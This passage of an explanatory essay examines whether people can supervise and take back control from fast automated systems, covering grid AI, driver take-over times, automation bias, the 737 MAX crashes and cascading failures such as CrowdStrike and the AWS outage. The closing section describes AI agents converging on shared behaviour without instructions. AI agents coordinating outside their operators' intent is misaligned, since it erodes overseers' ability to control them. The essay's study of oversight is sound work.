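Utilities use learned models mostly for the grid's slower tasks. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists utilities' uses of deep learning, including forecasting demand and weather, managing trees near power lines, and coordinating small devices.

A forecast can change what a conventional program does, though it doesn't control anything by itself. If a model underestimates tomorrow's demand by 2% on a grid carrying 70 GW, the schedule will be 1.4 GW short, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. People can correct the schedule if they notice in time, and reserves cover some of the error.

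#### Connection studies

Much of the recent money and publicity has gone to planning. Before a data centre or solar farm connects, engineers simulate whether the grid could keep running if a line or plant failed. The Genesis Mission, a research programme that the US Department of Energy launched in November 2025, aims to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, according to POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*.

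Its director, Dario Gil, gave an example in POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. A study of the Texas grid might cover 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 possible failures and 10 different days in five-minute steps. At 288 steps a day, this makes about 11.5 billion simulations, which Gil rounded to 10 billion. Conventional software would need 20 years to run them. Gil expects GridFM, a model that learns to predict the results of such simulations, to need two months.

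Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a newer $14.2 million project whose developers want to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. At that rate, the Texas study would take less than two weeks if each scenario is comparable to one of Gil's simulations. In Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*, the project's leader, Hendrik Hamann, says that connection studies for data centres now take minutes instead of months.

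The gain in speed is plausible because a trained model can skip most of the calculation. Accuracy is harder to establish in rare emergencies, which are the cases that matter most. Faster simulation also doesn't correct wrong inputs. In Spain, many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements. If planners assume that plants use the required settings, a billion simulations will all contain the same mistake. The targeting staff in the Minab case had a similar problem, since faster software didn't correct the old record of the school.

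AI also helps with paperwork. Gil says grid operators report that 80% to 90% of connection applications are deficient. Gil's department is developing software agents to help applicants fix errors before they apply. Planners can check this kind of work before it affects the grid.

#### Advice to operators

ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes using machine-learning models to give operators insights and recommendations in real time. At a meeting that December, guest speakers presented ERCOT's *A Roadmap toward Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (2025), a proposal for AI agents that operate established simulation programs while engineers stay in control. ERCOT created a department for data and AI in January 2026, and in April its chief technology officer asked a board committee to approve an AI strategy (Tirupati, 2026, *Approval of the Company's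 Strategic Plan for AI*). Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning.

Other teams are working on similar aids. Researchers at Arizona State University are leading a Genesis project to build an AI system that assesses stresses such as extreme weather and suggests solutions to operators, according to KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026). Engineers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies have built a tool that helps operators handle alarms, using an AI model that runs on the laboratory's own computers (Choi, 2026, in *Control Room of the Future*). This could help during a disturbance, when one fault can set off hundreds of alarms.

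All of these tools leave the decision with a person. They are at about level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same as Maven, while an ordinary relay is at level 7 or above. The most sophisticated software in a control room therefore tends to have less authority than some of the simplest devices on the grid.

#### Direct control

The clearest exceptions are in markets. Tesla's Autobidder, which has run the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, forecasts prices with machine learning, bids in the electricity market and charges or discharges the battery according to the results. Nobody approves each trade. The software controls only the battery, not the grid, because the battery's owner sets the limits and the market operator's program decides which bids to accept.

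Giving a learned model control of switches on the transmission grid would be a much bigger step, and the uses that ERCOT and the Genesis projects describe don't include it. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) still treats AI that can modify grid operations as something that may become possible as the technology advances. Saman Zonouz, the expert in the title, and his laboratory have shown that false data can fool AI systems. He therefore wants a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails, which seems a more realistic goal than an AI system that never fails.

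Adoption has been slow partly because utilities have a low tolerance for risk, as the Department of Energy acknowledges. A wrong switching command can cause a blackout, which is more serious than the financial loss from a wrong forecast. Fixed rules are also easier to test, since engineers can calculate exactly when a relay will trip.

#### New York's inventory

Even regulators don't have a full list of the AI that utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, Utility Dive reports. The commission's concerns include false outputs, cyber-attacks and "functional brittleness", and it will assess the utilities' safeguards. The utilities must also report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their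 AI use* (2026).

Utilities' known uses of AI are modest. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on the trees near its lines. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large customers. The utilities could go back to slower methods if these tools failed, so the "growing dependency" in Utility Dive's headline is not yet entrenched.

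The commission defines an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. This definition covers most of the systems that matter, but it groups programs that forecast demand with programs that open breakers. The inventories will be much more useful if utilities specify which systems act without a person's approval.

### Solar panels, batteries and cars

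For most of the grid's history, the important automatic controls were in power plants and substations. Now some are in millions of homes. A rooftop solar system's inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current, measures the local voltage and frequency many times a second and disconnects if either goes outside its limits. Control room operators don't approve the disconnection and often can't see it.

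One 5 kW rooftop system makes no difference to a national grid, but 200,000 of them supply as much as a large power plant. In the minute before the first big disconnections in Spain, homes and businesses increased their demand on the grid by about 317 MW, which the panel attributed partly to rooftop systems switching themselves off. Grid companies could neither monitor nor control most of these systems, which Bialek notes is why the causes of many disconnections are still unknown. Two inverter manufacturers provided investigators with useful data that the grid operators lacked.

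Home batteries and electric cars make it possible to choose when to use power. A company called an aggregator can combine thousands of them into a "virtual power plant", with software that controls which batteries discharge and which cars wait to charge. The owner might only specify that the car must be fully charged by seven in the morning. This is ordinary delegation, but learned models can also gain direct control most easily here, because a mistake with one car does little harm. Utility Dive's list of deep-learning uses already includes this kind of coordination.

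Mistakes can do more damage when many devices follow the same instruction. If a million cars each start charging at 7 kW when a cheap tariff begins, demand jumps by 7 GW. In a grid carrying 70 GW, that is a 10% mismatch, as in the frequency example, and the frequency would again start to fall by 0.5 Hz a second if *H* is 5 seconds. British rules reduce this risk by making home chargers wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, so that demand rises by about 12 MW a second instead of all at once.

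Germany discovered a similar problem in its solar installations. Its rules required small inverters to disconnect as soon as the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, a sign of too much power. This was harmless when there were few of them, but by about 2010 they could have removed several gigawatts at once and turned a surplus into a shortage. From 2012 the government required changes to more than 300,000 installations, which took years because technicians had to visit so many of them. A company that can update its inverters over the internet could distribute a correction, or a bad setting, much faster.

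## Can people supervise fast machines and take back control?

A company can correct a bad inverter setting over the internet only if somebody notices it before the inverters disconnect. Any machine that people are supposed to supervise has a similar deadline. As a formula, the test of whether people can overrule a machine in time is

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time until harm and *t*(act) includes the time the action takes to work.

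The person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car might be reading at 120 km/h when the software detects a stationary lorry that it can't handle and sounds an alert seven seconds before the car would hit it. At 33 metres a second, the lorry is 233 metres away, and hard braking takes about 80 metres. The driver therefore has about 4.6 seconds to look up, understand the scene and press the brake. A driver who needs three seconds stops with more than 50 metres to spare, but one who needs five hits the lorry at nearly 50 km/h.

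On the day of the Iberian blackout, the grid operators met this condition while damping the oscillations, but not in the last 22 seconds before the grid began to lose synchronism.

Because of the signal delay, nobody can intervene in time to prevent harm while a Mars rover is driving. But NASA's engineers can check the plan before they send it, when any harm is still hours away.

The condition also assumes that someone is free to respond. The time to notice increases when one person serves many machines, as Waymo's remote assistants did in San Francisco, and has no upper limit if nobody is watching.

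### How long drivers take to resume driving

The most thorough measurements of how quickly people take back control come from cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured take-over time from the alert, or from the dangerous event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and situations ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

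They also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic (few studies) | +0.49 seconds |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 second |
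| Alert with sound or vibration instead of a visual one (few studies) | −1.41 seconds |

The first row makes the overall average hard to interpret. Drivers take longer when they have more time, and the slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so a long take-over time may only mean that drivers had no need to hurry. The effect of traffic is also uncertain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that heavier traffic made drivers respond faster, not slower.

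Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) cautioned that the participants knew they were in an experiment, and that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Averages also hide the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In the lorry example, a driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds stops easily, but one who needs five seconds may not stop in time.

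Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, want cars to predict how long their driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In the 100 articles they reviewed, recommended warning times ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed the calculation, most of the warning time was buffer, which averaged 6 seconds on top of a take-over time of 2.65 seconds. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers who can't yet see a problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

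Taking over also doesn't end the danger immediately. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

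This shows that a car maker can't assume a car is safe as soon as the driver takes over. The drivers may not have made things worse, since the gap was already shrinking and brakes need time to work.

### The ironies of automation

More warning time doesn't help operators who no longer know what to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued, using examples mostly from industrial plants, that automation tends to put operators in this position. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate, which are often the rarest and hardest. Meanwhile, the operator loses the routine work that used to provide practice.

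People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they have less because they are out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The unpractised operator then can't easily tell whether strange readings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

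Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that knowledge.

Bainbridge wrote that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance declined only slightly. Her claim is stronger than his results support, but his participants had about 24 signals an hour to look for, while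 the supervisor of a reliable machine may go months without a signal.

When a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, its supervisor can't follow the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer compensate.

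#### Evidence of skill loss

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Studies since then support part of this. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that practice at the controls alone isn't enough.

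Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This is a large drop, but the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of it.

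In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show what happens over a career. But people who never learn a skill are in a worse position to take over from a machine than people whose skill has faded.

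### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Even skilled people often don't use their skill when a machine has already given an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads people to overlook problems that the machine doesn't report and to follow its advice when it is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simplified flying task. All the students had gauges that they knew were always right, and some also had a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students took the action about 65% of the time.

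Experts make mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by nearly half when the suggestion was wrong.

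A supervisor who agrees with a machine 99% of the time may be checking a good machine carefully or not checking at all. One way to find out is to insert known mistakes and count how many the supervisor catches. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate makes operators distrust the system, so such tests work better in training or on a copy of the system.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

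The software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was less intelligent than a robotaxi's and only followed a rule that engineers had given it. Boeing had fitted the plane with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

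The aircraft has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor was stuck on a high reading, the reading stayed high after MCAS lowered the nose, so MCAS pushed the nose down again. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. To stop it for good, they had to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two other switches.

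#### Lion Air flight 610

In October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, the captain reported several warnings afterwards but didn't mention the switches.

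A new crew took off in the same aircraft on the morning of 29 October. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, describes what happened. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and messages about conflicting speed and altitude readings appeared. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The manuals didn't mention MCAS. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, and Lion Air hadn't bought the display.

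The captain kept the aircraft level by moving the stabiliser back each time MCAS moved it. Meanwhile, the first officer was searching for the right checklist, and air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem. The captain then handed over control without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. Over eight seconds, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After further MCAS activations, he was pulling on the column with a force of 103 pounds (about 47 kg) and still losing height. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

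#### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Boeing then told airlines about MCAS and how to counter it. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. According to Ethiopia's interim report, this crew did cut the power to the stabiliser. But they couldn't move the stabiliser with the manual wheel at the speed they were flying. The flight data suggest they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll for the two accidents to 346.

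American and Ethiopian investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB thought that a bird had most likely broken the sensor. It also objected that Ethiopia's final report was misleading in describing a lack of information on MCAS, because Boeing had supplied that information four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes NTSB comments that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the existing procedures. Indonesia's investigators also looked beyond Boeing and listed nine contributing factors, as Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610*.

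#### The four-second assumption

Even if these criticisms of the crews and the airline are fair, the design could still be bad, because Boeing relied on pilots to react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. It assumed they would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for. In a simulator test that a Boeing engineer described in 2012, one test pilot reacted within that time, but another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

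Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had reported it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. An international panel found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots recognise and respond to such faults.

The pilots noticed at once that something was wrong but needed too long to work out what it was, so the timing condition wasn't met. Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond with all the other alarms going off. One of its engineers had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS was working against his corrections, but Boeing's reviewers decided that crews could manage.

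MCAS is a case of people losing effective control, not of a machine-led takeover. Boeing set the system's purpose, and it could push an aircraft into the ground because it could move the stabiliser and was acting on false information. People could still withdraw it afterwards. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software.

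### Where each remedy works

The simplest remedy is to require a person to approve each action in advance. This works for decisions that can wait, such as a rover's next drive, but is too slow for a relay that must clear a short circuit. It also fails if the person approves by habit or sees only the same wrong data as the machine, as apparently happened before the Minab strike.

Supervision with a veto lets the machine carry on unless somebody objects. It saves labour and works well for slow processes with visible results, such as the five-minute dispatch of power plants. The 737 MAX crews could veto MCAS with the cut-out switches, but first they had to identify the fault among several alarms, and the Ethiopian crew found that cutting the power didn't undo what MCAS had already done. A veto is much more useful if it also returns the machine to a safe state.

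Limits set in advance don't depend on anybody's reaction time. Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser each time it activated, but not how many times it could activate. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without a correction, the column became too heavy to move. The new software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It normally activates only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Limits like these work when engineers can foresee the dangerous situations, but the designers of Spain's automatic load shedding had not foreseen them.

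Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. A factory robot can usually just stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a hundred robotaxis that stop on a ring road create a new hazard. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

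Regular manual drills address the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. Practice can work quickly, at least in experiments. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared were a second faster at their second take-over. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and people learn to expect familiar drills. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well to emergencies presented as in their training, but much less consistently to ones that came as a surprise.

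Drills also don't help unless somebody acts on poor results. The Lion Air first officer's training records had repeatedly shown difficulty handling the aircraft, and the airline's extra briefings hadn't solved the problem. Bainbridge pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice at work. That training is an unwelcome expense for a company that automated to save on staff.

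### When intervention makes things worse

All of these remedies except preset limits and automatic stops depend on people improving the outcome when they step in, but people sometimes make it worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the emergency pumps started automatically. Operators then cut back the flow because they wrongly thought the reactor had too much water, and the core partly melted.

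In 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know about the advice, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Experiments show a pattern similar to the one in these accidents. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Most of these experiments involved one-off judgements rather than control of a moving machine, so they provide little evidence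 about emergencies.

Human supervision can add more mistakes than it removes. Suppose a machine gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, which makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions. A supervisor catches 80 of them but also wrongly overrules 1% of the 99,900 correct decisions, adding 999 mistakes. The total rises from 100 to 1,019, so if all mistakes are equally harmful, the system does about ten times as much harm with supervision as without it.

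But if a machine error does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary intervention, the total harm falls from 10,000 units to 2,999. An emergency stop on a conveyor belt is worth having because stopping the belt without cause wastes only a few minutes. For a crew advised by TCAS, though, overruling the machine without cause can be as deadly as following it when it's wrong.

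## How does connecting systems change the risk?

An emergency stop works well on a conveyor belt partly because little else depends on the belt. If other machines need its output, run the same software or react to its movements, a fault can do harm in places the belt's operator can't see.

Connections have large benefits. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in 2025 partly with electricity from France and Morocco, and Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one update. But connections also let trouble spread in three main ways. In a cascade, one system's failure overloads or disables the next. In a common-mode failure, such as the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, many machines fail at once from a shared cause. Automatic systems can also do damage by reacting to one another, even if each follows its own rules.

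### How a cascade spreads

A small difference in load can determine whether the failure of one power line disconnects the others. Suppose three lines supply a town, each carrying 70 MW with a limit of 100 MW. If lightning disconnects one, the other two have to carry 105 MW each, so their relays disconnect them too. If each line had been carrying 60 MW, the remaining two would have carried 90 MW each and stayed on.

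Cascades can also pass between different kinds of network. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a mathematical model of such a pair. Each station supplies one computer and depends on that computer for control. The links within each network are random, with an average of *k* per node (a station or a computer), and a node works only while it belongs to its network's main connected cluster. A failure then spreads as follows:

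1. Some stations fail, and the computers they supplied stop.
2. Other stations lose their connection to the main cluster of the power network. They stop too, along with their computers.
3. The computer network now has gaps. Its links run differently from the power lines, so these gaps isolate other computers, and the stations that need them stop.
4. This opens new gaps in the power network, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

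If *p* is the share of nodes that survive the first failure and *W* is the share still working at the end, the chance that a node has no link to a working node is e^(−*kW*). For one network on its own, the result is

*W* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kW*))

and for two coupled networks it is

*W* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kW*))²

The square appears because a station and its computer must each have a link to a working node in their own network. A single network keeps a working cluster as long as *p* is above 1/*k*, whereas two coupled networks need about 2.46/*k*. With four links per node, these thresholds are 25% and about 61%. Solving the equations for *k* = 4 gives:

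| Nodes that survive the first failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, but the coupled pair looks only somewhat worse until its share of working nodes falls to about 31%, and then it collapses completely. An operator who watched only that share would get little warning.

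Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs can make coupled networks more vulnerable to random failures. A single network with such hubs usually survives these failures because most of them miss the hubs. In a coupled pair, a hub with a hundred links may depend on a node in the other network that has only one link, so the hub can fail when that node does.

#### Real grids follow power flows

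The main objection to this model is that it includes only links, while electricity divides among all available lines according to their electrical properties. A failure can therefore overload a line hundreds of kilometres away without disconnecting anything in between. The model would also count a town as failed if it lost its link to the main grid, even if a generator kept its lights on. Control rooms have batteries, so they don't stop as soon as a power station does.

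In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) compared the simple model with more detailed models of a power grid and its communication system. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable, because better communication let a controller reduce the load before more lines failed.

The 61% is therefore not an estimate for any real grid. The more useful result is that dependence in both directions can turn gradual decline into sudden collapse, though only if the coupling is strong enough. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that the collapse is gradual if enough nodes can work without their partner in the other network, as a computer with its own generator can.

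A communication failure can also do harm by hiding a problem. In August 2003, alarm software failed at a utility in Ohio. Its operators didn't realise they were losing power lines, so they didn't reduce the load in time. The blackout that followed left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity.

#### From a power failure to a remote assistant

A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 put out the traffic lights, which led Waymo's cars to send more requests than the company's remote assistants could handle. The cars added to the congestion while they waited.

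The cars and the assistants' computers still worked after the power went out, so nothing else had to break for this chain to continue. The chain also passed between organisations, from an electricity company to the city's traffic signals and then to Waymo. An engineer at the electricity company had little reason to know how often a robotaxi requests help, and a test of the cars alone wouldn't have revealed the problem unless it included a citywide outage.

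The failures spread mostly in one direction, because a stalled robotaxi can't cause more traffic lights to fail. They would spread more like failures in the coupled networks if traffic jams kept repair crews from reaching a damaged substation.

### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

In a common-mode failure, the machines don't have to be connected to one another. They only need something in common.

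The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. According to The Hacker News (2024), the main fault was that Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list that had only 20. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

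About 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But many of them belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. A bad update could spread through the network in minutes, but the crashes it caused blocked the usual way of sending a repair.

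Shared causes of failure also make backups much less useful than they seem. Suppose a hospital has two servers for the same job, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. If one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that stops both, they fail together about once in 10,000 days, which is 100 times as often.

A company can limit the damage by releasing an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. It later adopted staged releases for such files. But when security software is updated in stages, the last computers to receive the update wait longer for protection against new attacks.

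### When automatic systems react to one another

The cause of a failure is harder to identify when programs are following their instructions than when a file is faulty. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and trading programs that were following their instructions caused much of the damage.

The official account is a report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length. According to the report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in all. These contracts are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

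The fund's program tried to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, which makes sense if high volume means that there are many buyers. But some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, and they began selling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the fund's program would try to sell 9,000 in the next minute instead of 900, even if the extra volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

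The E-mini price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders. The E-mini then recovered to nearly its earlier level by 3:08 p.m. The pause came too late for some investors in individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m.

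Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by getting ahead of slower traders when buyers were scarce. There was also deliberate manipulation that day. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel. American authorities said these orders had contributed to the crash. The interaction between programs explains the speed of the fall better than it explains the initial pressure on prices.

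### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, had a similar problem in its own systems. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of one program left a major database service without a network address.

Computers find an online service through an address book called DNS, which turns its name into numbers. At AWS, one program continually writes new plans for which machines should receive the traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect independently, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October 2025, they interfered with one another:

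1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then got stuck on unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor put a much newer plan into effect and began a clean-up that deletes old plans.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to repair them. Each Enactor followed its rules, but AWS calls their interaction a latent defect because the designers had not allowed for such a long delay between the check and the change.

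Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. Meanwhile, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. When it tried to re-register them all at once, the attempts took so long that they expired, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

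New servers then started, but their network settings arrived late. Automatic health checks marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which left less capacity for customers. Engineers stopped this by switching off automatic removal. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage also crippled the messaging service Signal for hours.

This was an interaction followed by a cascade. AWS ran three Enactors in case one failed, but having more than one also made the conflict possible.

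### Could AI systems coordinate without instructions?

The trading programs affected one another without a common plan, and so did the Enactors. AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps, might also settle on the same behaviour without anyone telling them to. For example, car-charging agents from different companies could all choose the same hour because electricity is cheap then, without exchanging any messages.

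The simplest evidence comes from an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, first described in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) and published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Every agent in a simulated group started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree or rewarded them for agreeing, but with most models they tended to adopt the more popular option.

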